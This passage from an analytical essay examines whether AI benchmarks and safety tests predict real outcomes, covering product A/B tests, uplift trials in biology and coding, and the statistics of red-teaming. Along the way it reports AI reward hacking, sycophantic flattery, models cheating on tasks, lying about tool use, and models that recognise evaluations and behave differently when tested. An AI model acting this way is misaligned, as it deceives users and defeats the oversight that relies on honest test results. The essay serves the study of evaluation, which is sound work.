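Once a company adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on the uncertain changes in the middle. It ships changes with large gains on the evaluation without A/B testing them, so it stops learning how those changes affect users. Engineers may also learn to raise the score in ways that don't help users, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

In Schultzberg's simulation, changes with large evaluation gains brought users less and less benefit after a certain point. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31 percent of those it shipped failed to help, three times the promised limit. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of runs.

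The remedy is to A/B test a random share of the changes that would have shipped untested under the rule. When the company audited 40 percent of them, it detected the failure in 96 percent of runs, typically after three or four more rounds of changes. The audits can run while the change goes out to most users, so they cause little delay. But 40 percent is a high rate, and Schultzberg does not determine the best one.

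These audits do the work of a confirmatory trial, except that they never end and would apply even to a validated surrogate.

### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a media site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. The archive holds 32,487 tests. Schultzberg started with the 4,873 set aside for exploratory work and, after excluding those with faulty randomization or too few readers, kept one headline change from each of 183 tests. The evaluation used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get.

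The measurements were good, with an estimated 93 percent of the variation in evaluation effects and 74 percent of the variation in clicks being real rather than noise. Yet the ratings predicted almost none of the variation in clicks, with a corrected R-squared of 0.023. With a 10 percent risk limit, the threshold for shipping was a gain of 134 points. The largest possible gain was 100, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes.

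This result is weak evidence about AI evaluations. People wrote the headlines, and nobody changed an AI system. The judge rated clarity, but readers may click on a headline because it withholds the point, so an evaluation designed to predict clicks might have done better. The analysis also combined ten kinds of headline change, with 9 to 27 examples of each, too few to find or rule out a relation between clarity ratings and clicks within any one kind. Because no change shipped under the rule, the data could not test whether its error limit holds in practice. The exercise shows that an evaluation can be precise and still fail to predict A/B test results, and that the rule then defaults to testing.

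In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive to examine replacing the readers with an AI model. The model's raw responses recovered only 39 percent of the true effect on people. Calibrating them against human results closed the gap. But nobody can verify the calibration for a new kind of change without collecting human results again.

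### Records from working AI products

Three companies have published comparisons from AI products, and their results range from a very strong relation to almost none.

Meta's test of whether an evaluation predicts A/B results is the strongest. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's answer with a heart. They scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with changes in heart reactions in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95 (R-squared 0.90). None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

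The researchers then trained versions of the chatbot on the score. In an A/B test, the version trained hardest on it received 28 percent more heart reactions, so the score still correctly predicted the direction of the change. But the chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and strong training could teach it to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", so heart reactions had become a poorer sign that an answer was useful.

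*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a bank. Two versions that cut evaluation failures by 20 to 25 percentage points raised a customer satisfaction score by about 37 points. A version that barely improved on the evaluation had little effect on satisfaction. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They also measured every version against the same weak baseline, an agent that could only look up articles or transfer the customer to a person. Adding basic tools to that agent would improve both measures, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the evaluation can predict the effects of later, smaller changes. The bank had also used the evaluation to screen out poor versions before testing, which can distort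 the estimated correlation.

The most detailed account comes from Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with 20 A/B tests of new models, split into two phases of development. None of the correlations shown was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The most promising benchmark estimated the ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions. A higher ratio went with fewer dismissed suggestions in both phases, with rank correlations of −0.71 and −0.45, but the second could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.92 to +0.34. Higher scores on another benchmark went with both more accepted and more dismissed suggestions, perhaps because the benchmark rewarded models for making more suggestions of any kind.

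Gong and colleagues ran at most ten experiments in each phase, so they could have missed a real relation. They also didn't remove measurement noise as Schultzberg recommends. Even a much larger study would face another problem, because testing the model alone doesn't measure the effects of changes to the editor. When they kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, dismissals fell by 22 percent.

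### The user outcome can mislead too

A/B tests measure things a company can count, such as clicks or heart reactions, which are themselves substitutes for what users need. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. An evaluation that perfectly predicted those A/B results would therefore have supported releasing the update.

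An offline metric can also predict gains on one outcome and losses on another. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports an experiment on the shopping site OTTO in which a higher score on one common measure of recommendation quality predicted more clicks but a lower rate of purchases. A change that improves its main outcome may also worsen others. According to Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, its teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to prevent losses on secondary measures, such as more crashes or shorter sessions, which no offline evaluation had flagged. Schultzberg's rule limits the risk for only one chosen outcome, as bone density could predict fewer fractures on odanacatib but not the strokes.

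### The tier these evaluations could reach

On this evidence, most product evaluations are candidate surrogates. The Copilot benchmarks and the Upworthy rating clearly belong in that tier. Nubank's evaluation could count as a reasonably likely surrogate for large improvements to its own agent, since it has a plausible rationale and some supporting data. Meta's score has the best claim to the top tier, with a correlation above the 0.85 that Wallach and colleagues required for high strength in medicine. But the claim rests on ten versions of one chatbot, and it would apply only to heart reactions and only to models that nobody had trained on the score.

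The middle tier suits these products well. A company could release a product based on an evaluation that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, then confirm the benefit with an A/B test within weeks, whereas Makena's confirmatory trial took nine years.

Qualification for any developer's use is much further off. None of these studies tested whether a relation found at one company holds at another. There is reason to doubt that it would, because Nubank's evaluation includes checks specific to its product, such as whether an agent handles replacement cards correctly, and Copilot's results depended on the editor around the model. A public body could more plausibly qualify the procedure for testing whether an evaluation predicts A/B results, by specifying how many comparable changes a company needs, how it must correct for noise and how often it must audit. Each company would then have to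 supply its own record.

Product evaluations are still the easiest AI evaluations to check against real outcomes. The outcomes are common and appear within days, so an A/B test can count them. Companies can assign users to versions at random without putting them in serious danger, and can usually reverse a bad release. A large company may make hundreds of comparable changes, while the bone density analysis had about 15 usable trials. A regulator concerned with AI-assisted attacks has none of these advantages, because such attacks are too rare to count in an A/B test and too harmful to allow for the sake of data.

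## Capability scores compared with trials on people

Nobody can run a controlled trial of AI-assisted attacks, but researchers can run uplift trials, which compare people with and without AI on a task that would come before an attack. The result is still a surrogate for the harm, but a much closer one than a benchmark score, because participants have to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the work themselves. Researchers have run such trials in biology and software with models that had already done well on benchmarks.

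### What the biology tests measure

Experts write the questions in the main biology benchmarks. Some questions test knowledge, and others test whether a model can work out how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The figure comes from an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The writer helped run the laboratory trial described below.

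Developers used to treat low scores on these tests as reassurance, because they could argue that a model that did worse than experts would not give an untrained person expert help. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer make that argument, and they have built filters that block dangerous requests. A high score can lead a company to add such safeguards even though it does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with the model's answers.

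### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that question comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, while earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

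The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

On smaller measures, the AI group usually did better. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis designed after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

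AI had a much larger effect on novices in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices answered about 5 percent of benchmark questions correctly with the internet alone and more than 17 percent with AI. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1.42.

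### Why the laboratory result was so much weaker

Part of the answer is that the laboratory trial was too small. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

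The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the confidence interval includes that figure. But the trial refutes their forecast that 27 percent of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, which would have been about 21 of the 77.

The models' advice was also worse than their scores suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. In one task, participants chose materials and a method on a computer before doing any work by hand. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them then succeeded, which suggested that the rest lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked,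 so the success rate at the hands-on step could have been as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent.

This finding weakens the most popular explanation, that AI can supply knowledge but not manual skill, because many participants went wrong at a step where a model should have been most useful. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The internet group's success in growing cells fits this argument, since Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find that task hard.

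Manual skill still mattered somewhat. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like.

Participants may also have failed to draw out what the models knew, which AI researchers call weak elicitation. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret pictures. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues could check this. A more likely problem is that experts wrote the benchmark questions, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer.

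The age of the models is the explanation that matters most to regulators. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse. Better advice should help novices, but nobody can estimate how much from old transcripts. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future trials could find.

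### Amazon's test of attack plans

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a larger, later trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. It tested planning instead of laboratory work and allows a comparison across four fields. Before Amazon released a model, 527 participants with at most modest training wrote plans for fictional attackers. Some could use the model, and others had only ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had access to the model.

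The experts also judged how often the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. That frequency is a capability score, which can be compared with the uplift measured in the same trial.

| Field | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The model scored above Amazon's 10 percent threshold for expert-level instruction in every field. The chemical and radiological scores were almost identical, but only the radiological score came with material uplift. Amazon added safeguards for the radiological risk, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when testers repeated the trial.

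A finding of "no material uplift" still allows for some uplift. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. These rules protect against false alarms but make it easier to miss a real effect. The graders did see some improvement in the operational side of revised chemical plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' grades are themselves predictions.

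### Code that passes tests, and code that maintainers would accept

In software, researchers can check a benchmark's grader directly. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In an ordinary project, a maintainer also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the project's code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of the fixes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent. METR treated 68 percent as the best a model could do, so a model with a 34 percent approval rate received an adjusted score of 50 percent.

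After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is rough because, with only 47 human fixes, the true baseline could easily be as low as 55 percent or as high as 81 percent. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

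Some rejected fixes had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The models had one attempt each, but human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, so part of the difference comes from weak elicitation. The rest comes from what the tests measure, since a test can check whether code runs correctly without checking whether anyone would want to maintain it.

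A constant difference of 24 points would do little harm, because anyone could subtract it. Surrogacy depends mainly on whether approval rises when test scores rise. METR estimated that approval grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but called this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Five models are too few to show whether approval rises with test scores.

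The benchmarks also have problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Verified no longer gives a meaningful signal, partly because of contamination. OpenAI had recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work, and others passed incomplete work. OpenAI acknowledges that such results inform its decisions about safety and release. In the FDA's terms, this is a failure of analytical validation, so part of any mismatch between benchmark scores and real work could come from faulty benchmarks.

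### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) measured how long programming tasks took with and without AI. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. At the time, the leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so most people expected AI to save time. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

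METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates.

| Developers | Models | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned | Late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

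Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that these later figures are unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent admitted withholding some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. A participant in the first trial also described holding back important or daunting tasks, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*.

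METR suspects that its estimates understate the true saving, and a reanalysis supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 percent speedup overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. If the withheld tasks were even more suitable for AI, including them would have raised the average speedup. But the change from a slowdown to a speedup could also reflect practice or the different mix of people and tasks.

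Other evidence shows that the first result was unusual but not unique. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports mostly positive results from controlled experiments, though some found no difference or found that people spent considerable time checking the AI's work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a disappointing result much like METR's, in which an AI agent did not help engineers at a company finish more tasks or work faster. The agent did worst on the tasks most similar to those in the researchers' own earlier, cleaner tests. The researchers attribute this partly to the engineers' inexperience with agents, and expect productivity to change with practice.

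A benchmark also doesn't account for what an experienced developer already knows. A model that can solve a self-contained problem saves little time for someone who knows the code well, because that person must explain the job, wait and check the answer. Benchmark scores and trial results would still differ for this reason even with perfect tests and larger trials.

### Why these comparisons don't establish surrogacy

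Estimating trial-level surrogacy requires one data point from each of many trials, and even the 15 or so trials in the bone density analysis gave imprecise estimates. Biology has only one large hands-on trial. METR's two developer trials supply two points at best, which is too few to test a relationship because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. RAND's 157-participant trial on cyberattack skills adds a third field but no more data points for biology or software development.

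The horizontal position of each point is also unclear. Participants in Active Site's trial could switch freely among models from three companies, so no single benchmark score describes the models they used.

Setting the vertical position requires choosing which outcome to plot. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while individual studies typically used five. Researchers can't combine a trial that measures hours with one that measures satisfaction as if both used the same scale.

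A better design would give people the same task but different models. METR piloted this design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which should make recruitment easier. With perhaps a dozen models instead of two, researchers could plot differences in benchmark scores against differences in what people achieved.

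Such a design would also suit release decisions better. Active Site's control group could not use AI, and the trial blocked AI summaries in search results. Someone deciding whether to release a new model may care more about how much it adds beyond the models people already have.

### Why last year's trial may not apply to this year's model

A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but an AI trial's results can be out of date by the time they are published. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR's essay, and the results appeared six months after the trial finished. By then the mistakes that held participants back may already have been disappearing. Users also learn what to ask, and companies build better tools around the models.

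Any surrogate relies on the assumption that the next case will resemble the past ones. Even a well-established relation between scores and uplift might fail for a model that can carry out a task by itself, because the person's ability to ask good questions would matter less. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the scores may also become less informative.

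METR's essay proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers could keep using for releases in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for one of the leading biology benchmarks. The main obstacle was staff, since four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, although each group would still need enough participants. The proposal suits only releases that a company can reverse, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

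### The case for scores as early warnings

Defenders of capability tests can accept all of this and still want companies to act on a high score. Effective filters take months to build, and the METR essay argues that companies should have them ready before a trial shows an urgent need. A missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm, which costs money and annoys legitimate scientists whose questions the model refuses. On this view, the biology benchmarks may have been useful in 2025 because scores crossed the line before novices could benefit much, which gave developers time to prepare.

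The argument is sound for deciding when to prepare, even if the score doesn't predict the size of the danger. Drug developers use the QT interval in a similar way, treating a longer interval as a reason for caution even though it doesn't show how many patients will be harmed. A low score can also be useful, because a novice is unlikely to get answers from a model that can't answer the questions even when skilled testers try to help it.

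A threshold that every new model crosses, as with Amazon's for expert-level instruction, no longer helps anyone choose between models. Harder tests can reveal some of the differences. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from charts chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Only a trial could show whether scores on this benchmark predict what novices achieve.

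### What each test could be used for

The biology benchmarks are candidate surrogates for uplift, and one inconclusive trial is not enough to move them to a higher tier. They could still qualify for a narrower use, as kidney volume did with the FDA.

| Test | A use the evidence could support | A use it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Biology benchmark | Deciding which models need safeguards or a trial | Estimating how much a model helps novices, or removing safeguards after a high score |
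| Laboratory uplift trial | Checking benchmarks and estimating uplift for the models tested | Declaring a later model safe |
| Graded attack plans | Finding fields where a model needs more protection | Estimating the chance of a successful attack |
| Automated coding tests | Rough screening of models, once someone has checked the tasks | Predicting time saved or code accepted |
| Maintainer review | Checking and correcting the automated grader | Predicting the productivity of a whole team |
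| Developer trial | Estimating time saved by similar people with the same tools | Setting a lasting figure for AI's effect on programming |

Even the laboratory trial does not directly measure the outcome regulators care about, which is real harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That estimate connects trial results to that outcome, but it rests on judgment because there is no record of outbreaks to check it against.

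## Safety tests for rare or hidden behavior

Most catastrophic harms have no record to check a test score against, so developers often argue that a model is safe because testers sent it many dangerous requests and it complied with none. The strength of that argument depends on how rare the behavior is and on whether the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

### What a clean result proves

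Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) should shift a regulator's belief. The calculation compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer. The rate is some figure such as 1 percent if the risk is elevated, and half that if the risk is acceptable. Kaur uses half because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction.

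A clean result can occur under either hypothesis but is likelier under the lower rate. The likelihood ratio shows by how much. For n independent prompts with no harmful answer,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The regulator multiplies the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 halves them.

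Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.5 percent or an elevated 1 percent. Each clean answer multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. A run of 138 clean answers halves the odds, so a regulator who started with even odds would put the chance of the elevated rate at one in three. Clean answers to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, would multiply the starting odds by 0.07.

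If the elevated rate is 0.1 percent, the same 520 clean answers give a ratio of 0.77. The regulator's estimate of the probability that the model has the elevated rate falls only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. A model with that rate would still have a 59 percent chance of passing with no failures.

Solving the formula for n gives the sample size a regulator needs:

n ≈ −ln(target ratio) / (elevated rate − acceptable rate)

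A behavior ten times as rare therefore needs about ten times as many prompts.

| Elevated harm rate | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column would suit a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one.

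Kaur also argues that critics have become too dismissive of benchmarks, and points out that at a 1 percent failure rate, a clean run of 520 provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a 1 percent rate would fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate.

### The limit at 1.4 in 100,000

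Kaur assumes testers could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. A clean result from a test that size can meet the modest standard of halving the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000.

The limit depends on several choices. Requiring a hundredfold cut in the odds raises it to about 9 in 100,000, while comparing the elevated rate with zero instead of half lowers it to about 0.7 in 100,000. A budget of a million prompts would lower the original limit tenfold. A grader that also counts borderline answers as harmful will record a higher rate, which is easier to test.

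The least realistic assumption is that the prompts are independent. People usually write them from a limited number of templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its paraphrases. If prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Kaur argues that if a harm is rarer than the limit, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

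### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

A few attempts by a skilled attacker can reveal more about a model than thousands of fixed benchmark prompts. Suppose a red team's full campaign extracts a harmful answer from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the elevated rate of harmful answers is 0.1 percent, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to lower the odds as much.

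Another team might break 90 percent of dangerous models, as the first team does, but also 85 percent of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns by this team would together shift the odds that a model is dangerous less than one failed campaign by the first team. Developers who report only how often attacks succeed against dangerous models leave out the success rate against acceptable ones, which readers need to tell the two teams apart.

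These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure them, testers need a model known to have the dangerous ability (a positive control) and ideally an acceptable model for comparison. According to Kaur, developers routinely build positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers identify them as dangerous. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answer.

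A regulator could reasonably require positive controls before grading any safety test. Running the test on a model known to be dangerous would reveal whether the test is too weak to catch it. This check works only if a new model behaves like the control, and it may not if it recognizes the test.

### When the model suspects a test

Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts against its developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

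This doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, or that it behaves worse in ordinary use. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it. The figure would also matter less if the model raised this possibility just as often in real work, because it could not then change its behavior only during tests.

Other models do seem able to tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own work into these two categories. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In 27 percent of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 also reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated,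 compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations.

The 96 percent figure implies that a model could get a clean alignment result either because it behaves well or because it suspects a test. More prompts can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an unsafe model would recognize every test and behave well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 30 percent chance of a clean result, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.3, even after a million prompts. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it detects a test, its answers are no longer independent evidence.

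### Does suspicion change what models do?

A model that recognizes every test but acts the same anyway would pose no problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the user cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for cases where Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. It found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

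Changing a model's suspicion that it is being tested can help show whether that suspicion affects its behavior. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved more. This is good evidence that suspicion had reduced its misbehavior, although suppressing those features may have disrupted its judgment in other ways.

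A simpler experiment adds a sentence to the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the user peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, evidence that one version behaves much the same when told it is being tested may not apply to the next.

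OpenAI researchers found a difference in the opposite direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in agent safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in the tests and in similar situations in real use.

Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence, for example, might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behavior.

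Tests that make models look worse than they are can still mislead a regulator. The size of the gap varied between models and was largest for those that most often stated the wrong objective. A developer could therefore improve its score by making the purpose of the test clearer to the model, without making the model any safer in use.

### Forecasts checked against real use

A model could behave differently in real use even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested, because test prompts may not resemble real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Ordinary users are not attackers, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks misrepresent attacks. But a clean result doesn't establish an upper limit on harm in real use unless there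 is evidence that a model's behavior on test prompts predicts its behavior on real ones.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how a new model will behave after release by testing it on real conversations. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 unwanted behaviors, which range from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the forecast rates with the observed ones.

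They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the real rates. A selection of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | Previous model, in use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
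| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was for this behavior to become rarer, but it tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI says it has partly fixed.

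Across 60 combinations of a behavior and a release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation exists because some behaviors are far more common than others in every model, so it isn't comparable to the standard for a validated surrogate, which concerns changes. When the published forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the observed results are both measured as changes from the previous model, their correlation is only about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking.

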